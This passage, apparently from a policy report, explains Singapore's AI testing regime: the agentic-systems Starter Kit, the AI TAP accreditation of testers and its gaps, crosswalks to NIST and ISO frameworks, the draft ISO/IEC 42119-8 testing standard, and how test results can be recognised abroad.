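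IMDA announced a second kit, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, on 14 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), its four steps are to identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Testers examine which tools the agent used, what information it opened, what it decided along the way and whether it stayed within its permissions. In the gym case, the change to the waiting list would have appeared in the log. IMDA drew on the Sandbox to prepare the kit and consulted Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Singtel and Google.

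### How a tester gets accredited

The Pilot's participants had asked for an accreditation scheme. *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them* (Md Nur) reported that when the minister, Josephine Teo, announced AI TAP in May 2026, she said companies that wanted outside testing "naturally ask the question: who can I trust as a tester?" According to Singapore's Economic Development Board, EDB (2026), the Foundation explained the need by saying that nobody had clearly defined a qualified AI testing firm.

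AI TAP is for firms that sell testing of generative AI applications as a service. A firm that only sells testing software does not qualify. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, which sets out the scheme as it stood shortly before the launch, gives five criteria:

| Area | What the Foundation looks for |
|---|---|
| Technical | The firm can perform the specific tests it claims to, judged against guidelines such as the Starter Kit |
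| Good standing | A relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore |
| Finances | The firm is financially sustainable |
| Operations | It is ready for the work and has enough capacity |
| Business scope | Its actual abilities match the business it declares |

To apply for accreditation, a firm emails the Foundation, has a short conversation or answers a questionnaire, and then submits an application with supporting material. It pays no fee to apply or to be accredited. This keeps the scheme open to small firms and means the Foundation does not earn more by accepting more applicants. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply for renewal.

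The Foundation also says that an assessment does not cover reviews of governance processes, later changes to a system, ongoing monitoring, or risks from differences in deployment or from integration with other companies' systems. The Foundation does not always make clear whether "assessment" means its own check of the tester or the tester's check of an application, though most of the exclusions make sense only for the second. If a deployer replaces the LLM behind its chatbot a month after the test, the accredited tester's report no longer covers the product. The Foundation says that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that the buyer remains responsible for accepting the risk.

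The generative AI framework said accreditation should cover independence, but the published criteria do not mention it. In May 2026 Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said accreditation would let testers prove that "there is independence", but none of the five criteria bars a tester from having other business with its client. The Foundation may ask about this privately, but a buyer cannot assume that it does.

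### The first five firms

On 14 October 2026 the Foundation launched the programme and announced the first accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had tested applications in the Pilot or the Sandbox, and together they account for 18 of the 30 cases.

| Firm | Cases | Applications tested |
|---|---|---|
| AIDX Tech | 6 | Customer service and health chatbots, a platform for building AI applications, job matching, a chatbot for children and young people, misinformation detection |
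| Knovel Engineering | 4 | A productivity assistant for a public agency, a management chatbot, accounting agents, a voicebot for medical students |
| PwC | 2 | An internal chatbot and client emails, both for banks |
| Resaro | 3 | Clinical study reports, anti-money-laundering support, legal search |
| Vulcan | 3 | A manufacturer's internal chatbot, a Thai bank group's chatbot, a retailer's chatbot |

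These cases show the firms' experience, but not what they are accredited to test. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that the Foundation recognises firms for particular kinds of testing and that accreditation does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, AsiaOne reported. But neither the AI Verify Foundation's launch notice nor the press coverage gives the scope of any of the five firms' accreditation. This is the scheme's biggest practical weakness so far, because buyers need to know what a firm is accredited to test, not just that it is accredited. The Foundation could fix this by listing each firm's scope beside its name.

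Resaro is also a premier member, with a vote on the Foundation's Governing Committee. On its AI TAP pages, the Foundation calls the process independent but gives no rule on conflicts of interest and does not identify who assesses applicants or makes the final decision. There is no evidence that Resaro influenced its own accreditation or received special treatment. The committee's role is largely advisory, the other four firms were accredited without a seat on it, and Resaro already had three published cases. Still, the Foundation could easily remove the doubt by naming the assessors and stating that committee members take no part in decisions about themselves or their competitors.

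Testers also work in different ways that accreditation does not reveal. In *AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'* (정, 2026), a Korean newspaper report from AIDX's office, the firm's founder describes a database of about 10,000 test cases, sorted by risks such as threatening content, cultural bias and personal information. AIDX scores each answer from 1 to 5, with low marks for dangerous content and high marks for a suitable refusal. A ready-made collection of this size saves time, but experience from the Pilot suggests that a buyer will also need tests written for its own application.

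Before signing a contract, a buyer should ask an accredited tester:

- Which tests, risks and types of application does the accreditation cover, and when does it expire?
- Does it cover AI agents? The published criteria mention only the Starter Kit for LLM applications, and the kit for agents came out on the day the Foundation announced the first five firms.
- How many of the test questions will the tester write for this application, and in which languages?
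- If an LLM marks the answers, how often does it agree with human reviewers?
- What else does the tester sell to the buyer or to the application's developer?
- Which changes to the application would require a new test, and what would that cost?

Some buyers will need a different kind of check. For security testing, they can look for the accreditation that CREST launched in August 2026, according to Tarre's *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (2026). To check how a company manages its AI, they can look to the separate programme described in the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025).

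## Carrying the results abroad: crosswalks and international standards

A company that has its AI tested in Singapore may also have to satisfy customers and regulators elsewhere, who can ask for different evidence. Singapore has tried to reduce the duplicated work by mapping AI Verify to American and international frameworks and by leading work on an international standard for testing generative AI. Neither effort requires anyone abroad to accept a test report from Singapore.

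### Why Singapore wants foreign acceptance

Singapore's home market is small, so ambitious companies have to sell abroad. ProfilePrint, a start-up founded in 2018, makes a portable device that uses AI to judge the quality of coffee beans and other ingredients in ten seconds. Customers use it at more than 90 sites worldwide. Its founder, Alan Lai, said the company spent most of its time in contract talks proving that it could protect data and use AI responsibly (方, 2026, *新加坡 ProfilePrint 採 AI 治理標準 加速全球拓展*).

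The government has made a similar argument about cost. When IMDA released a crosswalk with American guidance in May 2025, the minister, Josephine Teo, said it would help businesses operating in both countries meet their AI safety obligations in each, the AI Verify Foundation reported.

Singapore also wants to shape international rules for AI. An IMDA release on PR Newswire describes the country as "influencing global norms for AI" and gives AI Verify's alignment with American standards as an example. IMDA also wrote an *AI Playbook for Small States* with Rwanda, which covers shortages of money, data and skilled people, and discusses practical tools such as AI Verify. Because Singapore is small, it can do little to make foreign companies run a Singaporean test, so it probably gains more if its methods become part of tests they already run.

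### What counts as acceptance

Four arrangements can help a company use its results in another country, but some require more than others of the people who receive the results.

| Arrangement | What it does | Who has to accept the result |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | Matches the requirements of one framework to those of another | Nobody |
| Technical standard | Sets out an agreed way of doing something | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
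| Certification | An outside body checks a product or organisation against a standard and issues a certificate | Buyers or regulators that have chosen to rely on it |
| Mutual recognition | Authorities in different countries agree to accept each other's tests or certificates | The authorities that signed, within the limits of the agreement |

### The three crosswalks

The first crosswalk, from October 2023, compares AI Verify with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). IMDA and NIST developed the crosswalk together. It lists the AI Verify checks relevant to each of the framework's 19 categories (NIST, 2023). Some matches are very broad. For example, it matches the category on identifying what kind of AI system a company has with every reproducibility check and many other checks.

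This crosswalk leaves out AI Verify's technical tests because the American framework has no testing software to match them with, according to *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The test results can still be useful. NIST's guidance suggests comparing a system's performance across groups of people, which the bank with the loan-screening software would already have done for men and women.

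The second crosswalk, from June 2024, covers ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The AI Verify Foundation says companies can use its toolkit to demonstrate alignment with the standard "without onerous cost". Wael William Diab, who chairs the international committee on AI standards, praised the crosswalk for supporting global harmonisation, but did not say the committee had checked it.

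Alignment in this sense falls well short of certification. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches only the controls in the standard's Annex A, such as having an AI policy and recording where data came from. It omits the main clauses, which include requirements to assess and treat AI risks. An auditor would have to check those clauses before issuing a certificate.

The third crosswalk, from May 2025, covers NIST's Generative AI Profile, which adds advice on generative AI to the risk framework. It is much more detailed than the first two, matching 212 suggested actions to individual AI Verify checks (NIST, 2025). It uses fewer than 60 different checks, so many of them are matched to several actions.

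The two older crosswalks no longer match the current version of AI Verify. Both refer to a section 12, on "organisational considerations", and the 2023 one also refers to reproducibility checks 3.13 and 3.14. But AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has only 11 sections, and its reproducibility checks now end at 3.12. The ISO crosswalk has nine groups of controls, and three of them (AI policy, resources and the use of AI systems) match only items in section 12. IMDA may have moved some of section 12's questions elsewhere when it revised AI Verify in May 2025, but a company using the crosswalk will have to find them.

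A crosswalk is also not a special endorsement. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* includes comparisons with Japanese and South Korean guidance as well.

### Following one requirement through a crosswalk

Action GV-2.1-005 in the Generative AI Profile is an example of how a crosswalk match can mislead. In it, NIST suggests that organisations create ways to protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe that the organisation is breaking the law or poses a well-substantiated risk to public safety.

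The 2025 crosswalk matches this action to AI Verify's check 1.6.1, under transparency. The check's wording seems to fit the action, because it covers a process for reporting an AI system's adverse impacts, "including protection for whistleblowers". But as evidence, the *AI Verify Testing Framework* requests only documents showing how end users and other external parties can report adverse impacts. This request does not mention whistleblowers or employees.

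Suppose a company has a complaints form on its website but no policy against punishing staff who raise concerns, such as a dangerous fault. It could attach the complaints procedure, tick "Yes" and point an American customer to the crosswalk. The customer would see a NIST action, a matching check and a completed answer, even though the company's staff had no protection. A careful reviewer would notice the gap, but only by asking for the whistleblowing policy.

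Another problem arises when one check matches many actions. Nine NIST actions, including ones on security, privacy and fairness, map to check 4.1.1, which is to run benchmarks and red teaming. For six of the nine, it is the only match. A company that had tested its chatbot only for toxic language might answer "Yes" to 4.1.1, and the crosswalk would not show that it had skipped the other tests.

Even a perfect match with NIST's framework would not prove compliance with American law, because the framework is voluntary. NIST also notes that not every suggested action applies to every organisation, and AI Verify does not give a pass or fail. A crosswalk works best as an index that helps a company find documents it already has. This can save a lot of time, but the customer still has to read the documents.

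### An international standard for testing

Two testers can both say they "red teamed" a chatbot even if one spent an afternoon on it and the other sent 27,000 prompts. Singapore has proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to make such testing more consistent. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, is responsible for the project.

The proposal covers systems that take a written prompt and return text, such as chatbots, summarisers and tools that write code. According to the copy from BSI, the British standards body, titled *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, it would define terms and give requirements and guidance for assessing quality, including safety. It would also cover how to interpret and document the results. The proposal treats red teaming and benchmarking as complementary. A benchmark scores a system against a preset target, while a red team adapts its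 prompts to find weaknesses nobody had listed.

Its red teaming covers only attacks through prompts, so it excludes data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from) and attempts to reconstruct training data from a model. It also excludes systems that work with images or speech.

The proposal also rules out fixed numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts. Like the Starter Kit, which sets no universal pass mark, it leaves some of the hardest decisions to its users. A standard written this way could require Changi Airport's testers to explain how they chose their sample, but they would still have to decide whether 100 conversations were enough and how many hallucinations the airport should tolerate.

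Singapore announced the proposal on 20 April 2026, as the committee began a five-day meeting there with more than 250 experts. The project was already well under way. *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), dates the close of voting on the new proposal (stage 10.60) to 10 June 2025. *Artificial intelligence*, from Germany's standards institute (DIN), gives the project's start date as 12 September 2025.

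In June 2026, ISO still listed it at stage 20.00, the stage for newly registered projects, and noted that a working group had prepared a draft. Testers therefore could not yet claim to meet a finished standard. Singapore called it an international standard in its announcement, but ISO classes it as a Technical Specification, a type of document for subjects that are still developing and may not yet have enough agreement for a full International Standard.

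The Foundation's direct role was small. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presents the proposal as Singapore's. EnterpriseSG (Enterprise Singapore) promotes local businesses and is the national standards body. The release says the proposal builds on IMDA's work, including AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the Sandbox. The only task it mentions for the Foundation is organising a side event with three panels on AI standards.

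The Foundation's indirect contribution was probably larger, since it runs the Sandbox with IMDA and develops the tools. The proposal cites Moonshot and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect as examples of open-source testing tools. It also cites joint tests by a network of national AI safety institutes, which are separate from the Foundation's work.

### Building a shared benchmark with MLCommons

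The Foundation has worked more directly on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit engineering consortium MLCommons. An English-only benchmark is of limited use in Singapore, where people may also ask a chatbot questions in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. The chatbot's safeguards may work less well in those languages, and a literal translation of the English prompts could miss insults or references that only a local speaker would recognise.

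MLCommons added French in February 2025, in partnership with the Foundation. On 30 May 2025 the Foundation presented a Chinese version at an event for almost 100 people. The Foundation's *Testing Real World Gen AI Systems* names MLCommons and NUS (the National University of Singapore) as the Foundation's partners on the Chinese benchmark, but does not explain who wrote the prompts, checked the language or validated the scoring. This makes the Foundation's technical contribution hard to judge.

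The Foundation's partnership with MLCommons may matter more for standards than for any one test, because MLCommons says it is contributing to ISO/IEC 42119-8. Two other standards in the 42119 series cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples. MLCommons does not mention the Foundation in its account of its work on 42119-8.

### Other routes to acceptance

Accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is the most established of these routes for a company whose foreign customers ask how it manages AI. An outside auditor checks the organisation against the standard, and an accreditation body checks that the auditor is competent. Accreditation bodies in many countries have agreements to recognise each other's work, but AI TAP has no such agreements. The relevant agreement may not cover ISO/IEC 42001, so a company still has reason to check.

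ProfilePrint obtained this certificate in April 2026. An earlier certificate for information security had reportedly cut the time it took to bring in a new customer by roughly half, but there was no similar figure for the AI certificate. Lai said that certification helped the company sort out its internal processes before customers asked about them. The AI certificate's main limitation is that it covers how an organisation manages AI, not how well a particular product works, so a certified company can still sell a chatbot that makes things up.

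CREST, an international body that accredits cybersecurity firms, offers a narrower route. Its accreditation for AI security testing should matter most to buyers who already look for CREST when they hire security testers, and less to a hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot's medical advice is accurate.

The Appia Foundation could become the AI Verify Foundation's most serious competitor, or a useful partner. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Appia in June 2026 with 13 initial members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens. Appia plans to turn international standards into specific criteria that assessors can check, and it wants companies to reuse evidence along the supply chain. If Google had shown that a model met the relevant criteria, a bank that built a chatbot on that model could pass on Google's evidence and have only its own part of the chatbot assessed.

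This would cut a lot of repeated work, but the bank would still need to test the finished chatbot, for the same reasons that led to the Foundation's Pilot.

Appia's advantage is its membership. Large customers such as Mastercard and Siemens could write its criteria into their contracts, which would give suppliers a strong reason to follow them. But when Appia launched, it had a plan and no track record, while the Foundation already had working tools and a year of case studies. Google and Microsoft are also premier members of the Foundation. They could bring its methods into Appia, or decide that one set of criteria is enough and focus on that.

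### Does anyone abroad accept the results?

In its announcements of the crosswalks and AI TAP, the AI Verify Foundation does not name any foreign regulator or buyer that accepts an AI Verify report or an AI TAP accreditation in place of its own checks. A private customer could accept one without announcing it, but a company should not assume that a foreign regulator or buyer will accept either.

The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions points out that an AI Verify report cannot replace the procedure that the European Union's AI Act sets for high-risk systems. A company could still reuse some of the test results in its technical file.

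Companies from outside Singapore took part in the Pilot and the Sandbox, so there is some foreign demand for the testing itself. However, these companies' own customers or regulators may not have accepted the results.

The safest approach is for a company to ask a foreign customer what it needs before testing starts. If the customer wants a certificate, a test report will not be enough, however good the crosswalk. If it wants evidence about the product, the company can agree with it on the tests and pass marks in advance, and include a term in the tester's contract that lets the customer see the full results.
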